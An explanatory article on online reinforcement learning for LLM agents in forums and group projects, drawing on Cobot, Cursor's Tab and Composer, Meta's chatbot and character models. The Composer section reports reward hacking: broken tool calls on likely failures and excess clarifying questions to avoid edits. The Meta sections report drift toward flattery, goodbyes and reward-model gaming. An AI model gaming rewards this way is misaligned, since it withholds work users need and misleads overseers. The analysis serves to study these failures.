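# Online Reinforcement Learning for LLM Agents in Forums and Group Projects

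## What does it mean for an LLM agent to keep learning in a forum or group project?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. An LLM agent is such a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by writing messages or using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers build an agent from two parts: the model, and a "harness" of ordinary code that composes the model's input, runs the tools and passes back the results.

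In a forum, a group chat or a shared project, an agent writes to several people at once. The reactions of individual members show how well it is doing, and so do group outcomes, such as whether a thread stays civil or a team finishes its work. Online reinforcement learning can use this evidence to change the agent's behaviour while people are using it.

In an invented example, five students, Marit, Joost, Leila, Tom and Ife, have six weeks to measure air quality around a school and write a joint report. An LLM agent in their group chat keeps the task list, posts reminders and edits the shared draft. The students can thank it, correct it, mute it or ignore it. At the end, a teacher grades the report.

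### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, set out the basic cycle. At each decision point the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number for how good the result was, and the environment moves to a new state. In the students' chat the state would take in the conversation so far, the draft and the days left, while an action would be a message, an edit or a decision to stay silent. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses; for an LLM, it consists of the probabilities that the model gives to possible texts. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less:

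G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, apply the same vocabulary to individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, distinguish older LLM training, where an episode is one prompt, one answer and one score, from agent training, where an episode runs over many steps and the agent sees only part of the state. For example, the students' agent would not know what Tom and Ife agreed on the bus.

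A program can compute the reward for a maths problem by checking the answer, but conversation offers weaker signals. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a reward that a program computes partly from keywords in the user's next message. "Redo" or "incorrect" contributes −1, and "thanks" or "continue" contributes up to +1. If the program used only keywords, it would count a sarcastic "thanks a lot" as praise.

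A policy gradient method turns rewards into changes of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, written θ. For an action a in state s:

∇J(θ) = E[(G − b) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here J is the expected return, E is an average over many tries, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The baseline b is usually the average return expected from that state. The term ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction that moves the weights to make the action more likely. The factor G − b, called the advantage, sets the size and sign of the move, so actions become more likely when their return is above average and less likely when it is below. Suppose returns in the chat average 0.4, and the agent gets a return of 0.9 after asking Joost directly for his sensor data. The advantage is +0.5, so similar direct questions become somewhat more likely. The update would be the same if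 Joost had been about to upload the data anyway, and only an average over many such episodes can show that the question made no difference.

Work on LLMs often uses two refinements of this idea. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits each update by clipping. Once an action's probability has moved a set proportion away from its old value, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline, and this critic is typically as large as the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between several attempts sampled from the same starting point. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about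 −0.6 each.

PPO and GRPO learn from on-policy data, meaning interactions produced by the current version of the model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that these methods discard their data after each update. Discarding data matters little when a computer can generate more overnight, but at ten messages a day, the students' agent would send only 420 in the entire project.

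### Two meanings of "online"

Many papers use "online" to mean training on fresh samples from the current model, before release and with no user involved. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, online reinforcement learning means that the current model repeatedly produces answers and immediately trains on them, while offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the same online process. The latest version of the model writes responses, a fixed rule or a reward model scores them, and training uses the scores to update the model. A reward model is trained to predict the score that people or an outcome would give.

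Researchers can also simulate a group this way. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one model plays every member of a team. At each turn, it generates several candidate messages from the same conversation, the software scores all of them, and the discussion continues from one chosen at random. This requires a scorer that can evaluate messages that were never sent.

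The other meaning of "online" is learning after deployment, from interactions with real users. An agent in a forum or group project needs this kind of learning. Gazi and colleagues contrast it with the agent that beat champion drivers at the racing game *Gran Turismo*. That agent did all its learning in simulation and then raced as a fixed controller.

A paper's title doesn't reliably show which meaning of "keep learning" it uses. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full cycle of deployment and learning. The deployed model records its interactions, and a server extracts written lessons from them, trains the model to behave as if those lessons were in its context, and redeploys it. The experiments used two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, with 1,280 or 6,400 game records per training round. Pass rates rose from round to round, but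 these experiments don't show whether the cycle would work on the few hundred ambiguous exchanges of a student project.

### Three ways a deployed agent can change

Updating the weights is the deepest form of adaptation because it can alter how the model responds in situations nobody wrote a rule for. It also takes a lot of resources, and in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out that an update that helps with one task can hurt others. Privacy is another obstacle. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems that improve themselves during deployment, notes that in many settings operators are not allowed to log user feedback centrally for retraining.

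A second approach leaves the model frozen and lets a small learner, usually a bandit, choose among a limited set of options. A bandit tracks how well each option has worked and balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones. *OLIVIA* (2026) builds one from the model's final layer, which normally scores each possible action with a fixed row of numbers. OLIVIA replaces those rows with adjustable ones that start from the model's original preferences and change with feedback. The options can also be entire models, as in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025), or styles of reasoning, which *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) covers.

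With the students, the agent might choose among a public reminder, a private reminder and silence. Learning to choose among three options takes far less data than training billions of weights, but the agent can never discover a fourth option. The standard bandit also assumes that an action doesn't affect the next state, but a public reminder on Monday may well make Tuesday's conversation less friendly.

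The third route is memory. The harness stores text from earlier interactions and later adds it to the model's input, which changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights. This is called in-context adaptation. Consumer products already work this way. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the assistants that keep persistent memories of their users. The gains can be large. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent stored verdicts on its past work, along with later corrections. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only retrieve from a static collection.

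Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared weight updates with memory. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks in four environments: a code repository, a suite of applications, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. The unchanged model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks. GRPO weight updates alone raised this to 37.0%, the best memory policy alone to 49.4%, and the two together to 51.6%.

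Agents that could reread old attempts in memory looked things up less often, which saved time, but on the database tasks they increasingly submitted answers without running any test queries. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking. On the database tasks in the longest of the four streams, GRPO alone also did about as well as the best memory policy, so the advantage of memory may shrink as experience accumulates.

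The experiment behind this ranking was too different from a group chat to assume the ranking holds there. An automatic grader marked every attempt, and the best memory policy kept only attempts that passed. The agent also made 16 parallel attempts at each task per round, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Memory would probably still be faster than weight updates in a group chat. If Marit writes that the teacher wants metric units, a stored note can affect the agent's next message, while a weight update would need many examples of the same point.

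### What a group adds

The members want different things. Leila would like a reminder every evening, but Tom finds reminders patronising and mutes the chat. An agent that maximises the average of their reactions might settle on a reminder every other evening, which suits neither. Gazi and colleagues describe the general trade-off, which is that pooling data from many people makes early learning less erratic but pulls the policy towards the average person. Partial pooling, which mixes shared and individual estimates, is a compromise. It helps when the agent addresses people separately, but in a shared chat all five members still read the same message.

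The teacher's grade, the result that matters most, arrives on day 42. With a daily discount of 0.9, it counts on the first day for 0.9⁴², or about 1%, of its value. A discount closer to 1 would give the grade more weight, but the return would then also include six weeks of unrelated events. The usual remedy is to reward an earlier result, such as a finished section, or to combine members' reactions with the group's outcome in a composite reward. The underlying difficulty is working out which step in a long sequence caused the result, a problem Zhang and colleagues call largely unsolved even for a single agent using tools.

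Other people also affect the outcome. Suppose Ife rewrites the whole draft over the final weekend and the report earns a top grade. Every reminder the agent posted over the six weeks now precedes a success, including the ones that made Tom leave the chat. With one group and one grade, no calculation can separate Ife's contribution from the agent's. Separating them would take many groups, and preferably some random variation in what the agent did.

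The students' tastes may also change. They may enjoy long lists of ideas in the first week but want one-line answers by the fifth. Some of the change is a response to the agent. For example, once Joost learns that a reminder always comes, he may stop keeping track of his own deadlines. A policy fitted to the first three weeks would then be out of date for the last three.

The agent also can't reset the group and try again. If it names Joost in front of the others as the person holding up the work, it cannot rerun Monday with a gentler message to see whether that would have gone better. GRPO needs this comparison. The agent could draft 16 messages and send one, but nobody would react to the other 15, so a model would have to score them by guessing how these five people would have reacted. Trying out uncertain actions can also do harm. In the health apps that Gazi and colleagues discuss, a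 badly timed prompt can lead a user to delete the app, which ends both the learning and the help.

### The nearest existing systems

Searches of preprints up to November 2026 found no LLM agent that takes part in a real group and keeps updating itself there from both members' reactions and the group's results, though they would miss a product that its maker has not written up. The parts exist separately. Cobot, a pre-LLM chat-room agent from 2000, learned from a live community, and the company behind the coding assistant Cursor retrains its model on live use by individual programmers. *GCAgent* (2026) reports that LLM agents spent 350 days in real group chats and raised message volume by 28.80%, which it attributes to the system's tools for building agents, managing dialogue and adding plug-ins.

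The closest match is an LLM facilitator for small groups, described in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first recorded 432 conversations among three-person teams, along with the members' ratings and task results. The teams discussed policy, negotiated over real money and chose a charity, each time with an LLM facilitator that used prompts written by the researchers. One LLM then drew lessons from the records, and another edited them into a playbook of rules. An LLM judge, calibrated against human annotators, compared each new version of the playbook with the last.

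The facilitator used the final playbook of 53 rules with 154 new groups. Members reported less friction than those in the first study (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale), and the facilitator took about a quarter fewer turns. Liu and colleagues conclude that task results held up. None of the differences in task results was statistically significant, but all were declines, and the share of negotiations that ended in a valid agreement fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. The comparison was also between two separate studies, without random assignment, and the second set of participants began with lower expectations of an AI facilitator. Each group met the agent for about an hour, and the playbook stayed the same throughout the live study, so nothing that members said or did changed how the facilitator treated them or the next group.

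## What happened when an agent learned from a whole online community in 2000?

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met to talk. For five months in 2000, it learned from anyone who chose to reward or punish it. Cobot had no language model and picked its unprompted actions from a list of nine. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that the agent learned the strong preferences of a few devoted users but very little about most others.

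### The community and the agent

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a computer research centre. Its users moved through rooms that existed only as written descriptions, talked to whoever was there, and typed verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act out gestures. By 2000 it had about 5,000 active accounts, and many users had known each other for years. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held 5 to 20 people.

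Cobot was already popular when it began to learn from rewards. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2000) describe how it counted who used which verbs on whom, then used the results to tell users who behaved like them or interacted with them most. Before Cobot answered these questions, users directed about 3 in every 1,000 of their actions in the room at it. Afterwards they directed over 50 at it, more than twice as many as at the next most popular occupant. Some users began competing for a high place on Cobot's list of favourite playmates.

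Until May 2000, Cobot had almost always waited for someone to approach it. That month the researchers let it act unprompted and gave users a way to train it. They tested the new software in a private room first, partly to find out how often it could speak without annoying people. They kept the old services running throughout because much of Cobot's persona came from them.

### Nine actions and two kinds of reward

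Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. In four of them it started a topic, either by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics section of the *Boston Globe*. Two others began a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announced a theme, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agreed joined in. Cobot took its theme from a recent remark, using a noun for one action and a verb phrase for the other. It could also comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet"), introduce two people it had never seen interact, or stay silent.

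Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time to give Cobot a positive or negative number. Cobot also counted some of the verbs people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. Counting these verbs made training part of ordinary conversation, but the feedback was somewhat ambiguous because people often used them playfully.

Cobot credited any feedback to its most recent unprompted action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. This rule sometimes credited the wrong action. If a user hugged Cobot for a witty answer to a question, the reward could go to a roll call from two minutes before. Isbell and colleagues accepted these errors as noise in the training data.

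The right action also depended on the situation, which Cobot described separately for each user. Its features recorded how active the user was, how much attention they were getting, and how many of their regular companions were present. Other features covered the recent use of eight groups of verbs, the general pace of events, the room, and whether anyone had recently held a roll call. The last feature was always 1 when the user was present.

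The policy was linear, so each feature had one adjustable weight for each action, and a positive weight made that action more likely. The weights on the always-on feature captured which actions a user liked regardless of the situation. A linear policy is quick to train, but it can't learn a rule that depends on a combination of features, such as "hold a roll call only if the room is quiet and this user's friends are here", unless someone adds that combination as a feature.

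### A separate learner for each user

The researchers chose to learn a separate value function for each user, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each state. Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. The researchers gave three reasons for not pooling everyone's feedback to train a single value function.

People have different tastes, so Cobot had to consider who was in the room. A single learner could have received a list of those present as extra state features, but it would have had to learn from the data that these features mattered more than the rest.

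Feedback was also scarce. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a later paper on the project, reports fewer than 700 training examples a month. Cobot still had to learn quickly, because users would soon stop training it if they saw no effect. About 250 people can be present or absent in 2²⁵⁰ combinations, far too many to learn about one by one. Each user therefore had a separate learner, which needed to describe only that user's situation.

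The third reason was fairness. The researchers expected a few people to do far more training than everyone else, and didn't want them to control how Cobot behaved towards the whole room. Suppose ten people are present, and one wants a particular roll call every time while the other nine have no preference. A plain average of their policies would give that roll call a probability of 0.2, up from 0.11 if nobody had a preference. More rewards from the same person could not raise it further.

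Every user's weights started at zero, so Cobot treated newcomers as if they liked all nine actions equally, regardless of what it had learned from other users. The partial pooling that Gazi and colleagues describe would have started newcomers closer to the community's average taste.

### Sharing control among people who disagree

The researchers refer readers to *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, by team member Shelton, for details of how Cobot learned and combined its policies. Shelton starts from the problem that different people's rewards are not comparable. Someone who gives rewards twice as large as everyone else's should not get twice the control. People who know they are training a system will also adopt all sorts of reward strategies to steer it.

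Shelton's method gives each person present an equal amount of voting power, which the person can concentrate on the situations that matter most to them:

π(a | x) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(a | x) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation x, and s stands for a person. That person's vote for the action is vₛ(a | x), and αₛ(x) is the share of their voting power they assign to the situation. Each person's votes add up to 1 across actions and their shares add up to 1 across situations, so a person who takes more influence in one situation has less in the others.

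The algorithm votes on people's behalf. It uses each person's rewards to estimate their ideal policy and how much each situation matters to them. It then adjusts everyone's votes until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own votes.

The algorithm stores people's preferences rather than their votes because each person's best vote depends on how the others vote. For example, if one person wants only action A and another wants an even mix of A and B, the second person's best vote is entirely for B, so that the two votes average to an even mix. If the first person leaves, that old vote would make the agent do B every time, so the algorithm has to calculate a new vote from the second person's stored preference.

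Shelton tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent moved around two loops that met at a junction. One source rewarded trips around the left loop, and the other rewarded trips around the right. The trained agent picked a loop at random at the junction and then went around it quickly. Shelton points out that adding the two rewards would have given the agent no reason to visit both loops. Averaging the two ideal policies would have left it hovering near the junction. In another simulation, with three delivery points, the agent adjusted its policy without further training after one source of reward left.

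Shelton also claims that no source could gain by lying about its rewards, since the algorithm already casts the best vote on its behalf. The paper doesn't prove this. In a Nash equilibrium, no source can gain by changing only its own vote, but a false reward can also change the votes the algorithm casts for other sources.

It is unclear how closely Cobot followed this procedure. Isbell and colleagues describe its algorithm as a variant of policy gradient, while Shelton's simulations used a least-squares fit to estimate preferences. The rewards in those simulations also came from a program and were consistent, unlike those from LambdaMOO's users.

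### What Cobot learned

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Users responded to 3,171 of them, or one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 people, of whom 218 responded 20 times or fewer and only 15 responded 50 times or more. The most active trainer, whom the researchers call User M, responded 594 times, equal to nearly a fifth of the actions that received feedback.

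For the vast majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to uniform, choosing each action with a probability of about 0.11. The researchers suggest that most people gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and that some may not have had a consistent one.

User M wanted roll calls, and Cobot's policy for this user chose them with probability 0.99. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was 0.03 for User M, against 2.2 for a uniform policy. Entropy this low means almost all the probability went to one of the two kinds of roll call. User S, who responded only 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot learned to choose those with probability 0.38, and the policy's entropy was 1.93.

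The same two users illustrate Shelton's point about scale. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) add up the size of each user's rewards and punishments and get 607.63 for User M and 105.93 for User S. That averages about 1.0 per response for User M and 1.5 for User S. User S may have felt more strongly, or may just have had a habit of typing "reward" twice.

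The training also affected what Cobot did in the room. When User M was present, its choice of actions shifted strongly towards User M's preferences, and it became more even again after User M left. The same happened with User S, but less strongly.

A few other users appeared to want different things in different situations. User O disliked roll calls most when Cobot kept repeating them, while User C's preferences changed during a series of roll calls. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it differently there. The researchers found these patterns by comparing the weights on each situation feature with the weights on the always-on feature. They report no test of whether the differences could have arisen by chance. Their main further evidence was that the patterns made sense to people who knew the users.

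### Why the rewards fell while Cobot was learning

Reinforcement learning normally counts as successful when the average reward rises, but Cobot's fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues argue that this does not mean users liked Cobot less, and offer two explanations.

The first is that users' tastes change. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and the researchers had often seen people there enjoy an object at first and later find it irritating. They admit this is hard to measure, and their evidence is mostly their own experience as users.

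Their second explanation is that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Once Cobot mostly did what they wanted, they had little reason to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. The logs offer some support for this, because total feedback fell along with the balance of rewards over punishments. If users had become angrier, punishments should have replaced the missing rewards. Users M and S also gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned their preferences well. But users who lose interest in training also stop giving feedback, and the logs don't show whether a user was satisfied or had lost interest.

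The same problem would affect the agent in the students' group chat. Suppose Marit thanks it for its first ten reminders, then stops thanking it although she still finds them useful. If the agent scores silence as zero, the reward it records for reminders will fall, and it may start sending fewer.

Isbell and colleagues therefore judged Cobot by whether the policy it learned for a user matched the rewards that user had given, and whether its behaviour changed when that user was present. For User M, ranking the actions by reward and by learned probability gave almost the same order. This is good evidence that the algorithm worked on noisy feedback from real people, but not that they enjoyed Cobot's company more as a result. To find that out, the researchers could have alternated the learned policy with a random one, week by week, and asked users which weeks they preferred. They had no such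 control, and they considered the experiment virtually impossible to replicate.

### What Cobot's reward left out

The group's later papers describe other work on Cobot. Kearns, Isbell and colleagues (2002) connected it to the telephone in *CobotDS*, so that users could call in and exchange messages with people in LambdaMOO. Eighteen users besides the researchers tried it. The 2006 paper describes how Cobot learned by imitation, for example by observing how other people responded when a particular user hugged them. However, its coverage of reinforcement learning is limited to the same five months and nine actions, although the team had planned to add more actions to keep Cobot interesting.

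The 2006 paper also describes the complaints more fully. Some users said that Cobot filled the room with noise, and others that it had changed how people behaved there. The researchers had to add a command that temporarily stopped Cobot from speaking aloud, and they let trusted regulars order it to ignore particular people. Using the silence command was a clear sign of disapproval, but Isbell and colleagues do not list it among the signals that trained Cobot. Rewards from sincere trainers also counted the same as rewards from people teaching Cobot to be a nuisance.

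The researchers hoped that Cobot would learn the preferences of both individuals and the community, but all its rewards came from individuals. If a comment pleased User S but ended a good conversation, Cobot received only User S's reward, unless somebody else punished it. Cobot already collected much of the information needed for a community reward. For instance, an introduction succeeds if the two people keep talking to each other, and Cobot counted who talked to whom. But it used these counts only to describe the situation, not to score its own actions, so an introduction that began a friendship earned nothing unless somebody rewarded Cobot for it.

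## How do deployed systems learn from individual users' reactions?

Commercial assistants get far more feedback than Cobot did, because they have many more users and can learn from ordinary use as well as from deliberate ratings. Companies have used this feedback to retrain code-completion models, coding agents and chatbots, in one case several times a day.

An explicit signal is one a user gives to rate a response, such as a thumbs-up. An implicit signal is something the user does for another reason, such as keeping a piece of code or asking the same question again. Implicit signals are plentiful and easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two problems. The data contain no definite negatives, since a user who does nothing may have disliked the answer or just moved on. The data also have selection bias, meaning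 the responses people react to are not a fair sample of all responses.

Chatbots lack the clicks that search engines learn from. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tries mouse movements and eye tracking instead, and finds that behaviour differs widely and depends strongly on response length. A model trained on such signals might therefore learn to change the length of its answers without improving them.

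### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

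Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter that estimates whether the user will accept a suggestion and hides the unpromising ones. Cursor chose to train the suggestion model itself, using a policy gradient. Suppose the model should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

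0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion below that threshold. The model does not need to be given the value of p. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.

The policy gradient needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

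Multiplying the two figures (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users previously saw 100 suggestions and accepted 30, they would now see 79, still accept about 30, and reject about 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the gain came from suggestions the model no longer made. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether programmers finished their work faster or wrote better code.

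Tab's learning problem is among the easiest in live learning. One person sees one suggestion and either accepts it or doesn't, so it is much clearer than with Cobot which action led to the reward.

### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor has also applied live training to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the person directing the agent is harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real sessions avoids guessing how that person would respond.

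Each cycle took about five hours. Cursor collected billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converted users' responses into rewards, and used the rewards to update all the model's weights. It then tested the new version for regressions, meaning anything that used to work but had become worse. The tests included CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the company's own engineers. If the results were good, Cursor deployed the new version and began collecting data from it.

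The short cycle kept the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and could reinforce a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards were so noisy that training needed large batches.

The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare versions given to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (waiting time) fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without giving the number of users or the statistical uncertainty. They suggest a modest improvement, though the first two measures may overlap with the rewards used in training.

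Cursor used live training to supplement training in simulation. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run in imitations of real Cursor sessions, where the agent could attempt the same problem several times, which it can't do with a real user. It is unclear whether the live training still runs. By November 2026, the product menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok, a model from xAI, under "Models".

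### How Composer gamed its rewards

Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions by which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in ten, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Its expected reward is −0.8, compared with 0 for a broken call. Training would make honest attempts less likely but would not directly penalize broken calls. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, broken calls could become more common without ever receiving a positive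 reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and giving them a negative reward.

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This looked more like good behaviour than the first hack, because some of the questions were useful and Cursor wanted the agent to ask when a request was ambiguous. But the reward did nothing to discourage questions as they became more frequent, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

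Tab also earns zero when it makes no suggestion, and this is intended, because the programmer can keep typing. But if Composer doesn't make a requested change, the user still needs it. The students' agent would face both situations. It should often stay silent when friends are talking, but if Ife has asked it to merge two drafts, it would be failing at its job if it had learned to avoid risk by asking more questions.

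Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. They add that a reward that captures what users want must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but the rewards behind both hacks did not capture what users wanted. Training on users' frustration could correct the model only after Cursor changed how it counted broken calls and missing edits.

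### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta tried a more explicit signal, the Love reaction, which users of its Meta AI chatbot can give by holding a finger on a response and choosing a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these reactions to train the model, although only about 0.1% of messages received one.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of first-day responses that a new user gave a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is a correlation, and users who already liked the chatbot may have both given more hearts and returned more often.

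The researchers then trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, to predict whether a response would get a heart. They increased the proportion of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive cases. They labelled every other response as negative, including useful ones that users hadn't marked. Even so, the reward model predicted group averages well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts.

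For the final training, the researchers combined the heart reward with a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3. They kept those two weights fixed and trained three versions with different weights on the heart reward. Each version then received at least a million prompts in a live A/B test. The table shows the change in hearts in that test, the change in the helpfulness score, and how often responses contained the word "bye".

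| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 responses. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain because its confidence interval almost reaches zero. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

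The model learned to say goodbye more often because people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful.

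The reward model also conflicted with safety. Users rarely reward a refusal, so it gave low scores even to correct refusals, and filtering the data barely helped. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Han and colleagues proposed, but had not tested, counting the heart reward only when a response already scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye could then still earn the reward at the end of a conversation, but not as a reply to a question.

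### What happened over repeated rounds

Seeing how these problems develop over time takes more than one round of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight came out after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. Engagement was Meta's goal, and the tests don't show whether people were better off.

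The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses. The researchers also trained models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes, but decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave their thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so the model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers above clarifying questions. Composer's reward had instead pushed it toward asking questions. In both cases, the number of questions depended more on which responses were rewarded than on whether a question was needed.

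Thumbs-up also clustered around the compliments at the end of a conversation, which encouraged flattery. They were more common in some kinds of conversation than others, so a reward model could predict them accurately by recognising a romantic role-play, without judging the response. And if a user was already happy, the model tended to score the latest response highly because of earlier ones. Nie and colleagues therefore used these predictions only to help choose good training examples.

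Version 12 learned to score well with the reward model in ways that didn't please people. On conversations from users, the reward model gave it a win rate of 70.7% over the old version, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations its win rate was only 43.7%, and in the live test usage fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

The researchers trained the same starting model on conversations from either the latest version or earlier ones. Training on the latest conversations led to 10.6% more use per active user, which supports Cursor's case for short cycles. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred response in 61% of live-chat comparisons from its latest batch, but in only 50–51% of those from three later batches, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the conversations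 or to the difficulty of judging live chat.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier turns. An agent that posts daily in the same group would also keep reading its own earlier posts, and could copy their style in the same way.

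### Learning from what the user says next

A heart reaction shows that something went well, but a written correction can also show what to change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of information to train the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, while the agent is in use.

A second model judges each of the agent's messages by what came next, such as the user's reply or an error from a tool. It scores the message as good (+1), bad (−1) or neutral (0), and can do this several times and take the majority vote. A reply like "That worked" counts as good, and asking for the same thing again counts as bad. GRPO works by comparing several responses to the same prompt, but the user has replied to only one, so the system uses the score itself as the advantage. Without a baseline, a user who complains about almost everything would make almost everything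 the agent says less likely.

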